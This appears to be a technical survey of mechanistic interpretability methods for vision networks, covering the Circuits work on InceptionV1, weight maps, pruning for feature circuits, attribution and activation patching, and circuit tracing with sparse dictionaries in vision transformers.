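A feature can become unreadable and then readable again. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines models that pass images through a vision network and then a learned interface to a language model. The researchers showed the models grey photographs and probed for the object and its usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. In two of the models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both properties became harder to read in the vision network but were readable again after the interface. The interface receives the photograph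 only through the vision network, so the information that identified the object must still have been there, in a form the linear probe couldn't read. Probing only from the interface onward would have suggested that this information first appeared there.

Sanghavi took pairs of images and replaced the distance component of one image's activation in a transformer with that of the other, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the distance probe remained one layer later and 18% remained four layers later. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. But each layer has its own probe, and if two probes read different directions, the swapped component could remain in the residual stream and still have little effect on the later probe. Comparing the probes'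 directions would help to separate these explanations.

The boat probe's direction at layer 6 can be compared with the hull, sail and water directions in a similar way. If it is close to a weighted sum of the three, the probe is probably detecting boats by combining those features. If a large part of the direction remains after subtracting that sum, and that part still predicts boats by itself, the network may already have something like a boat feature at layer 6, and the search for its inputs should begin there instead of at layer 9.

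## Reading from the weights how a convolutional network assembles a feature

A probe can show where in a network boats become detectable from the activations, but not which earlier features the network combines to detect them. In a convolutional network, the weights provide part of this information. They are the same for every image, so a large weight between two neurons is a real connection, whether or not the neurons usually fire together.

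The best-known attempt to read these weights is the Circuits project, in which a team at OpenAI and its collaborators tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They published the work as a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. In the first article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, the weights between features form circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

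### From thousands of weights to a rule

A 5 by 5 filter that takes input from 256 channels has 6,400 weights, too many to make sense of as a list. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe how the project made them readable. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose a neuron and establish what it responds to.
2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to that neuron, positive or negative.
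3. Label each of these channels, usually with a feature visualisation.
4. Draw each channel's weights as a small map, with one cell for each position in the filter.
5. State the rule that the maps imply.

The maps are easy to interpret because of the way a convolutional neuron computes its output. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the neuron's value at position $p$ is

$$u(p) = b + \sum_c \sum_\delta w_c(\delta)\, a_c(p + \delta)$$

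where $a_c$ is the activation of input channel $c$, $\delta$ is a position relative to the filter's centre, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The map for channel $c$ is the set of weights $w_c(\delta)$. A positive weight means that the neuron's value rises when channel $c$ fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it falls.

Researchers had long examined first-layer weights directly, because those connect to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In later layers, a weight from channel 217 can't be interpreted until someone knows what channel 217 detects. Voss and colleagues compare labeling channels to naming variables when reverse-engineering a compiled program. Although the weights are exact, a rule read from them is only as accurate as the channel labels.

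### Why a weight map shows arrangement

Take an invented car detector with a 3 by 3 filter and two inputs, one for car windows and one for wheels:

$$w_{\text{window}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = -5$$

In a picture of an upright car, suppose the window input has a strength of 1 at all three top positions, and the wheel input has a strength of 1 in the two bottom corners. The response is

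$$(1 + 2 + 1) + (2 + 2) - 5 = 3$$

If the car is upside down, the windows are along the bottom and the wheels are in the top corners:

$$(-1 - 2 - 1) + (-1 - 1) - 5 = -11$$

The network sets this to zero, so the detector stays silent.

A second detector has the same bias of −5 but flat maps, in which every window weight is 1 and every wheel weight is 2.

| Picture | Response with the maps above | Response with flat maps |
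|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 3 | 2 |
| Wheels above windows | 0 | 2 |
| Windows alone, at the top | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels alone, at the bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Windows alone, at the top, twice as strong | 3 | 1 |

At ordinary strengths, both detectors need windows and wheels, but only the first needs them in the right places. The two would be hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs, because nearly all cars in them are upright, but their weight maps show the difference immediately.

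In the last row of the table, very strong window activations with no wheels produce the same response as a whole car, because the neuron adds up evidence rather than requiring both windows and wheels. Reading the weights can't establish whether photographs ever produce window activations that strong, which is a limit of the method.

### Curves from lines and smaller curves

The curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues found that when an earlier and a later curve detector prefer the same orientation, the 5 by 5 map of weights between them contains a curve of strong positive weights, surrounded by weights that are close to zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore adds up small curves that lie along a larger one, each tangent to it.

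When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. *Curve Detectors* reports that the early detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the late ones don't respond to them. The inhibition probably helps explain this difference.

The inputs to the line detectors can also be read from the weights. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that colour-contrast detectors excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. This holds for contrasts of every hue, so both red-green and blue-yellow borders can excite the line detector.

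The same article reports that if one curve detector prefers curves turned 90 degrees from another's, its weight maps are turned by about 90 degrees too. The researchers call this *equivariance*. It makes the rule easier to test, because someone who has worked out the rule for one curve detector can predict the maps of the others before looking at them.

### A car detector that feeds dog neurons

The real car detector, in the mixed4c layer, has the same arrangement of positive weights as the invented one. Voss and colleagues also show this by taking all the weights at a single position in the filter, treating them as a direction in the previous layer, and computing a feature visualisation for that direction. Repeating this for every position gives a grid of pictures with windows above wheels. The grid is quick to read, but each picture can show only one thing, so the grid fails at positions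 where the neuron responds to several.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, and no neuron is dedicated to cars. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that it creates some polysemantic neurons even when it could have kept the features apart. They attribute this to superposition, which lets the network use fewer neurons.

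This makes the feature much harder to trace through the weights. A researcher who has labelled one of these neurons "dog" will find a strong positive weight from the car detector and may conclude that cars are evidence for dogs. Tracing back from a later vehicle feature, the researcher may find that its strongest inputs are dog neurons. The connections are real in both cases, but the label "dog" leaves out the neurons' response to cars.

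### Dog heads that face left and right

ImageNet has about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. One group of these neurons forms two mirrored paths over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each path inhibits the other. Later neurons take positive input from both paths and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

The maps show how the parts are arranged at each stage. For example, a detector for a head with a neck has positive weights for the head on one side only. Where the paths join, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts meet at the same point.

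The maps are evidence that the network doesn't rely only on detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which would be a simpler way to recognise heads facing either direction. But Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections from the parts of the head to the later head detectors. These bypass the two paths, so the mirrored circuit isn't a complete account.

The team also tested the circuit by removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks. Olah reports in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the network then misclassified animals that faced right. The slides don't include error rates or results for left-facing animals, which should be much less affected if the paths are as separate as the maps suggest.

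### A curve detector written by hand

People can find a plausible story in almost any set of pictures, including weight maps. The project's strongest check was to build a curve detector from the inferred rule and test whether it behaved like the real one.

For *Curve Circuits*, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, without copying InceptionV1's learned values. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program followed the sequence that the researchers had inferred from InceptionV1: edges form lines, lines form small curves, and lines and small curves form larger curves.

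They then showed both networks drawings of curves with many radii and orientations and compared the neurons' tuning. The hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones across the whole range.

This is good evidence that the rule is enough to produce a curve detector with similar tuning, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only this rule, because different weights can produce similar tuning. The match is less likely to be a coincidence, however, because the researchers read the rule from the network's weights instead of adjusting a model until its tuning matched.

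The copy also handled changes in colour and texture less well than the learned detectors, which are largely unaffected by both. Some of the many small weights that the team didn't explain may account for the difference.

### Skipping a layer

Sometimes the most informative connection is between neurons two or more layers apart. Voss and colleagues calculate *expanded weights* for such pairs by multiplying the weights of the layers in between. For a neuron $c$, an input $a$ two layers earlier and the neurons $b$ in the middle layer,

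$$E_{c \leftarrow a} = \sum_b W_{c \leftarrow b} * W_{b \leftarrow a}$$

where $*$ combines two spatial maps by convolution. Two 3 by 3 maps give a 5 by 5 map. In practice, the researchers get the same result by replacing each nonlinear step in the network with the closest linear one and computing the gradient of $c$ with respect to $a$.

The curve maps already show expanded weights. In that part of InceptionV1, a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the input to fewer channels before a 5 by 5 convolution. These channels are often polysemantic, so the researchers multiply the two sets of weights to see how the 5 by 5 convolution's outputs connect to the wider layer before the reduction. This ignores one step where the network sets negative values to zero.

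Expanding the weights can also simplify a rule. Neuron 208 in mixed3b responds to black and white at its centre with colour around it. Its strongest inputs are several detectors for borders between colour and black-and-white, and it isn't obvious what they have in common. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre.

But ignoring the nonlinear steps can make a connection disappear. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond when fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, whichever side has the detail. Let $x$ be the amount of detail on the left minus the amount on the right. A simplified version of the circuit has two neurons in the middle layer:

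$$A = \max(0, x), \qquad B = \max(0, -x), \qquad \text{boundary} = A + B$$

The boundary detector's response is 3 whether $x$ is 3 or −3. The expanded weights replace $A$ with $x$ and $B$ with $-x$, which add up to zero. Someone who read only the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine detail has no effect on the detector. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector, mixed3b 345.

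Suggested remedies include finding the largest gradient that one neuron can have with respect to another, or calculating the gradient on a particular image. On a single image, either $A$ or $B$ is active, so the two effects no longer cancel, but the result describes that image and may not hold for others.

### The connections left out

A diagram of a circuit usually shows a few of a neuron's strongest inputs and leaves out a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the computation happens in this tail.

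A long tail of small weights could matter as much as a few large ones. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with a weight of 1 and 250 with a weight of 0.02, and all of them fire at strength 1. The five strong inputs contribute 5 in total. If the small weights are all positive, they also contribute 5. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.3. We therefore can't judge from the sizes of the weights alone whether it is safe to ignore the tail. We also need to know their signs and which inputs fire together.

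Superposition is another reason not to dismiss small weights. If the next layer spreads a car feature evenly over nine neurons, the feature's direction $v$ has nine entries of 1/3. Suppose the car detector has a weight of 0.3 to each of the nine. The connection to the feature as a whole is

$$v^\top w = 9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.9$$

which is three times as large as any single weight. In a list of connections between neurons, this would look like nine modest links to unrelated dog detectors.

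The published examples were also favourable ones. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues say they chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easy to see. Olah estimates in his slides that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. They therefore understood the later layers, which contain the car and dog detectors, much less well.

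### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies the choice of connections in the car circuit, and how much of the car neuron's original response would remain if only those connections were kept. They also point out that explaining the car neuron by a wheel detector leaves the wheel detector itself unexplained. Their method automatically selects connections back to the pixels and measures how well the remaining circuit reproduces the feature.

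The unit they remove is a kernel, which is the set of weights from one input channel to one output channel, the same thing as one of the project's spatial maps. They look for a small set of kernels that keeps the feature's activations close to their original values, and they don't retrain the network afterwards. There are far too many combinations to try, so they give each kernel a score:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\,a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

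Here $a_{h,w}$ is what the kernel contributes at one position of an $H$ by $W$ grid, and the derivative is how strongly a small change in that contribution affects the target feature $f$. Their product estimates how much $f$ would change without the contribution. The method adds up each kernel's scores over many images, keeps the kernels with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 60 filters in each of several networks, including an Inception network, by comparing each filter's responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after pruning. This score and two similar ones worked about equally well, and all three did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. This is a reason to be cautious about selecting connections by size, as the Circuits project did. However, the methods differ, because the project mostly ranked the inputs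 to one neuron from the previous layer, while Hamblin and colleagues ranked kernels across many layers.

The clearest result concerns a filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. The filter originally depended on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit with only 13 of them produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. The main path in this circuit detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although the filter's feature visualisation suggests something far more complicated.

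Some features survived the removal of 99.9% of their kernels, while others deteriorated after far fewer were removed. Correlation is also a lenient measure because it ignores changes in the overall size of the responses. A pruned circuit could score well and still produce activations too weak to have their usual effect on the next layer.

#### Separate circuits within one neuron

The scores depend on the images, so pruning can also find the kernels responsible for a neuron's response to one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to examine a polysemantic AlexNet neuron that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once to preserve the neuron's response to the terriers and once to preserve its response to the cylinders.

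Each circuit kept its own response at levels of pruning that badly damaged the other. The two shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers divided the same images into two random mixtures of terriers and metal, and the two resulting circuits were nearly the same. The neuron therefore seems to combine two separate computations rather than detect a subtle property that terriers and cylinders share. This supports what Olah and colleagues had argued about polysemantic neurons from feature visualisations and weights.

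Experiments on a circle detector in the same network also supported composition. The researchers drew quarter-circle arcs of different orientations and sizes, then pruned the network to preserve the detector's response to one of them. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for an arc at a different orientation shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. The detector also has separate circuits that inhibit its response to right-angled corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares.

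Circuits for whole categories are much larger. Andrade (2025) pruned a network separately for each category and found circuits with an average sparsity of 45.3%, which kept 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy. Roughly half of the network therefore remained for each category, so there is little reason to expect a category such as boats to fit in a diagram with 13 connections, though that may be realistic for a coloured dot. In related work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that the overlap between category circuits ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

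### How the claims have held up

The claim that people can understand the connections between features has held up fairly well for curves and other simple shapes, with support from both the hand-written network and the pruning results. Treating individual neurons as the features has held up less well. Gorton, whose dictionaries filled gaps among the curve detectors, describes polysemantic neurons as a major limitation of the original project that its members recognised at the time. *Zoom In* had defined features as directions, and neurons are only one kind of direction, so replacing neurons with dictionary entries changes the project's practice more than its theory.

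A more recent study questions whether even a single direction is the right unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper that Cammarata also worked on, trained dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions, called blocks. One block in InceptionV1 was active for curves at every orientation $\theta$. As a drawn curve rotated, the block's output $m(\theta)$ followed a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

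$$m(\theta) \approx m_0 + \sum_{\omega} \left(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

where $m_0$, $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ are fixed vectors, and $\omega$ is the number of times the wave repeats in a full turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the curve neurons, and Gorton's additional features, are slices of one continuous representation. This fits the rotating weight maps, which would then be samples of a single rule that changes smoothly with orientation. However, the method assumes that features come in blocks, so it is likely to join things that an ordinary dictionary would separate. The neuron maps remain accurate, because the next layer's weights connect to individual neurons, but the number of curve features to explain changes, perhaps from ten or more to one.

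*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the symmetry. It proves that if a network as a whole is symmetric, its layers are too, provided that the network's behaviour largely determines its weights. The theorem can explain the rotating maps in an ImageNet classifier only approximately, because photographs have a usual way up and the classifier is therefore only partly symmetric under rotation.

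Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that similar circuits form in different networks. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but had not systematically compared the circuits behind them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds an example from a less similar architecture, a vision transformer that builds curves from lines much as InceptionV1 does. There is no comparable evidence here for the car and dog-head circuits.

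Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with fewer connections might remove the problem of small weights. Researchers have since tried this in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), models trained with most weights at zero had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In the sparse models, an automated method could explain up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

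The low figure for ordinary models doesn't contradict the curve circuit, which relies on whole maps between labelled neurons in a vision network rather than single weights. Sparse training also produces a different network, so a readable circuit in the sparse model doesn't explain how an existing classifier detects boats. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a possible workaround, training a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

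## Tracing a feature's sources on a single image

A convolutional network's weights show which connections exist, but not which ones matter for a particular photograph. For example, a car detector may have a large weight from a wheel detector, but the wheel detector will not activate if a hedge hides the wheels. The weights of a vision transformer reveal even less, because attention recalculates for each image how much information every patch takes from the others. Researchers therefore also trace features by running the network on one image, changing an earlier feature and measuring the effect on a later one.

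### Replacing an activation

Take the invented classifier with a hull detector at layer 5 and a boat detector at layer 9. Four steps measure how much the hull detector drives the boat detector on one photograph:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record the boat detector's activation.
2. Run it again, but replace the hull detector's activation with a baseline value.
3. Let the network recompute all the later layers.
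4. Subtract the new boat activation from the old one.

If replacing the hull detector's activation with a baseline value lowers the boat detector's activation from 6 to 2, then the hull detector accounted for 4 of the 6 on this photograph, relative to that baseline.

What the test measures depends on the baseline. Zero suits a sparse feature, which is off for most images, but it may be an unusual value for a neuron whose activation is usually around 5. With the mean or median, the test measures the effect of the difference between the activation in this photograph and its typical value. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from running the network on a second image, as when Huang and Chang copied activations between pictures of black shapes.

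The second image should differ from the first only in the property under study, which is hard to arrange with photographs. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet photographs in which software had cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background, so that a zebra on grass became plain grass. Background features then have nearly the same activation in both images, and swapping them changes almost nothing. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because the circuits they find describe the object. But if a boat detector relies on water, two images that both show the sea would hide the water's contribution.

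The four steps above measure the hull detector's total effect on the boat detector. The hull detector may also feed a mast detector at layer 7 that feeds the boat detector, and the measured drop includes that route. To isolate the direct connection, the researcher has to hold the features in between at their original values.

If silencing a feature leaves the output unchanged, the result is harder to interpret than a drop. Suppose the boat detector outputs the larger of the hull and sail activations, and both are 3. Silencing either one leaves the output at 3, and silencing both reduces it to 0, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Later parts of a network can also make up for a missing earlier part, a complication that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists as self-repair. Testing features in groups as well as individually catches some of these cases.

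### Estimating the effect from a gradient

A layer may have thousands of features, and ablating each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as a class score or a later feature's activation. The formula assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of inputs.

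The assumption often fails. Suppose the boat detector computes $\max(0, 2h + 3s - 4)$, with hull strength $h = 1$ and sail strength $s = 2$, so its activation is 4. The gradient with respect to the sail is 3, so attribution patching predicts that removing the sail will lower the activation by 6. The activation can't fall below zero, so the real drop is 4. On a photograph with the hull but no sail, the detector is off and the gradient is zero. Attribution patching then predicts that adding a sail would do nothing, but a sail of strength 2 would switch the detector on.

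The size of such errors is best known for language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching and found that they were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$) and that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The gradient method still did better than a slower automated search that patches connections one by one, so a rough ranking can be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong.

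More recent work tries to correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of the language model GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, which suggests measuring those few exactly and using the gradient for the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to curvature and corrects it with one more derivative calculation. That correction wouldn't help with the boat detector above, because its formula is made of straight pieces that meet at a sharp corner and has no curvature to measure.

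In vision transformers, plain gradients seem to do worse still. Żukowska and colleagues looked for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, using 128 correctly classified photographs per class. Their method, Vi-CD, replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from the object-free image, and drops the connection if the class score hardly changes. On a standard vision transformer, it kept fewer than 10% of the connections and almost all of the accuracy on the target class. Circuits chosen by plain gradients performed about as well as random ones. Averaging gradients along the path between the two inputs helped, but these circuits needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy.

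These accuracies come only from photographs of the target class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every image would also score perfectly, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the accuracies.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Once a method has selected a set of features, two measurements show how much of the network's behaviour depends on them. Let $G$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, in which every feature has its baseline value. To measure $m(C)$, researchers keep the circuit's features and ablate all the others. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains:

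$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness applies the same formula to the network without the circuit, $G \setminus C$, so a lower value means a more complete circuit:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the full network gives "boat" a score of 12 and the empty circuit gives it 2. The circuit alone gives 9, and the network without the circuit gives 4. Faithfulness is then $(9 - 2)/(12 - 2) = 0.7$, and completeness is $(4 - 2)/(12 - 2) = 0.2$. Both formulas subtract the empty circuit's score because the network produces those 2 points whatever the photograph contains. Some papers report 1 minus completeness, here 0.8, so that higher is better for both measures.

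A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a network can recognise boats from hulls or from sails, a circuit with only the hull features might have a faithfulness of 1. With the hull features removed, the network might still score 12 by using the sails, so completeness would also be 1, which is the worst result for a circuit that should contain everything relevant.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that omits the features that lower the "boat" score might score 14 on its own, for a faithfulness of 1.2. This matches the network less closely than a faithfulness of 1.0 would, even though the value is higher.

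### Dictionaries at every layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies these tools to sparse features. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images). They chose settings that left less than 15% of the activations' variance unexplained. Their residual replacement model is a graph whose nodes are these features and whose edges connect features in neighbouring layers. Each layer also has an error node for what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

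Before tracing any features, the researchers labelled 200 per layer by hand, or 6,600 in all. They looked at the patches that activated each feature most as well as the whole images, because an early feature may fire on a single patch and be hard to identify from the full image. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside one patch rather than across a boundary. Five layers later, another feature responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

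The researchers also rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were features and which were neurons, and 16 people from outside the field did the same task. Both groups found features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret. Tracing a familiar object backwards may therefore lead to a layer where the sources are real but have no obvious name.

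The catalogue also contains position detectors, which fire at a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image shows there. In early layers they are sharply localized, and together they cover the whole image.

### Selecting sources backwards

The importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

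where $u'$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset, and $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes. Suppose $u$ is 3 on this photograph and its median is 1. If each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the class score, the connection's importance is $2 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. A strong connection counts for nothing if the later feature doesn't affect the score.

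The search starts at the end of the network:

1. In the last layer, select the $k$ features with the most influence on the class score.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's importance over its connections to the features already selected, and keep the top $k$.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its connections to all later features. Suppose a texture feature adds 5 to the class score through features outside the circuit, while a colour feature adds 2 through a feature inside it. The older ranking would select the texture feature, whereas the backward search selects the colour feature because it connects to the existing circuit. The resulting circuit is more connected, but it can leave out large effects that pass through other features.

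Images have far more tokens than the short sentences usually studied in language research, so computing every token-to-token connection separately would be too slow. The researchers instead computed only the sum over all pairs of tokens. This shortcut made the calculation about 200 times faster, and computing a circuit takes a few seconds.

To deal with noisy gradients, the researchers also extended an existing method, LibraGrad, to the autoencoders' features. LibraGrad removes or reweights some of the backward paths through attention and the rescaling steps, so that the parts' contributions, plus a term for the network's constants, add up to the output. The corrected gradient is no longer the true slope of the network's output, so the usual argument for attribution patching doesn't justify using it. The justification has to come from ablation, which measures what the selected features do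 in the network.

### How well the circuits hold up

The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For the transformer trained on labels, the scores in per cent were:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | 1 − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 81.0 | – |
| Neurons, plain method | 23.0 | 95.2 | – |
| Neurons, backward search and corrected gradients | 61.4 | 94.2 | – |
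| Random features | 30.2 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Features, plain method | 64.9 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| Features, backward search | 74.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| Features, backward search and corrected gradients | 94.1 | 99.6 | 54.5 |

Feature circuits were far more faithful than neuron circuits found with the same method (94.1% against 61.4%). The gradient correction contributed more than the backward search, raising faithfulness by about 20 points for feature circuits and 35 for neuron circuits. The full method was less faithful in DINOv2 (85.1%) and CLIP (82.3%), but it again beat the alternatives.

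These percentages are areas under a curve. The researchers varied $k$ from zero to the size of the largest dictionary, measured each circuit's faithfulness, capped at 1, and combined the results. A score of 94.1% therefore doesn't mean that a circuit small enough to draw keeps 94.1% of the class score. The diagrams in the paper show three features per layer, and circuits that small may keep much less.

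The areas also explain why random features score as high as 78.1% on 1 minus completeness, since removing a large enough random set destroys any prediction. Removing the plain neuron circuits did great damage (95.2%), yet on their own these circuits preserved less of the behaviour than random neurons did. Damage after removal is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the computation.

Neither measure tests the connections between features, so a method could pick the right features in every layer, connect them wrongly and still score high on faithfulness. The researchers therefore added a causality score. They ablated the circuit's features at one layer and measured the proportional fall in the circuit's features at later layers, then averaged over layers and circuit sizes. The average fall was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random features.

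This number bears most directly on where features come from, and it is much less impressive than 94.1%. All information passes from layer to layer through the residual stream, so what kept the later features active after the ablation must have come mostly from features outside the circuit or from the error nodes. Because the test silences all of a layer's selected features together, it supports the claim that they jointly feed the later ones but doesn't confirm any single connection in a diagram.

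### From green to Granny Smith

The main example is a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, traced with three features per layer. From layer 0 to layer 5, the selected features respond mostly to green. Detectors for round shapes appear at layer 6, and a detector for round fruit replaces them by layer 8. At layer 9, a feature appears that fires only for Granny Smiths, and its sources include both colour and shape. This feature persists to the end of the network and dominates the prediction.

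Much of this circuit is storage rather than composition. The researchers compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers and found that the most similar feature in the next layer was always part of the circuit. In most layers, the strongest connection led to that feature, as expected if the residual stream were carrying "green" forward.

In one exception, between layers 3 and 4, two features feed a later one with similar weights. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the later feature's direction, and their combination has a similarity of 0.62. This suggests that the network builds the later feature from both. However, another layer 3 feature has a similarity of 0.68, so the directions alone don't show whether it does.

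The Granny Smith feature first appears between layers 8 and 9. Features labelled "green" and "round fruit" feed into it, but the error node, which represents what the dictionary couldn't describe, also seems to play a significant role. The explanation of the feature is therefore weakest at the step where colour and shape are supposed to combine.

Other circuits, such as the one for a tabby cat, have more parts. Fur texture and whiskers appear in the early layers. Whiskers and an eye feed into a cat's face feature at layer 9, which combines with stripes and animal fur to produce the tabby feature. Sources can also be things that aren't part of the object, such as graffiti for "freight car".

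Each of these circuits describes one photograph. In larger circuits, with 100 features per layer, photographs of the same class shared more features in late layers than in early ones. Two photographs of Granny Smiths may therefore activate the same apple feature through rather different early features.

### From colour contrast to a curve

To trace an intermediate feature, the researchers set the quantity $m$ to that feature's activation instead of the class score and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They applied it to a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve.

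The sources in layer 0 are colour-contrast features, which feed a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors feed a simpler curve detector in layer 2. That curve detector and further line detectors then feed the upper-half curve. InceptionV1 follows nearly the same sequence, and the researchers found similar curve circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP.

This supports composition more strongly than the apple does, because each stage looks different from the one before and the same sequence appears independently in the weights of another network. But there are only a handful of examples, and the resemblance is between diagrams that people have labelled.

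The same procedure shows one way a transformer can represent spatial arrangement. A feature at layer 3 responds to the left side of an object, and its sources include a broad position detector built from more precise ones. In CLIP, a detector for the bottom of the image and an object detector both feed a feature for the background at the bottom. The left-side circuit also includes an error node, so the identified features again don't account for all of the computation.

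### Other units and other measures of a connection

Three papers present methods that have the same aim but differ in design: *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024), *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025).

| Method | Unit | Measure of a connection | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
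| Kowal and colleagues | Cluster of image segments | Share of segments whose gradient points the right way | Suppressing concepts; correlation with the class score |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Neuron or channel | Activation times gradient | Removing circuits from a network with known concepts |
| Kwon and colleagues | Neuron or channel | Drop when the source is zero, plus shared top images | Class score after ablation; user study |

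#### Clusters of image segments

Kowal and colleagues start with 50 images of a class. At each layer they divide the images into segments according to the network's own activations, run each segment through the network by itself and cluster the results. The centre of a cluster is a concept. To connect two concepts, they train a linear classifier that separates the earlier concept's segments from random images, which gives a direction $v$. They then take each segment $x$ of the later concept and check whether a small step along $v$ would bring its activation closer to the later cluster's centre. The connection's weight is

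$$e = \frac{\text{number of segments that move closer}}{\text{number of segments}}$$

(The gradient formula as printed has the opposite sign, so it seems to lack a minus.)

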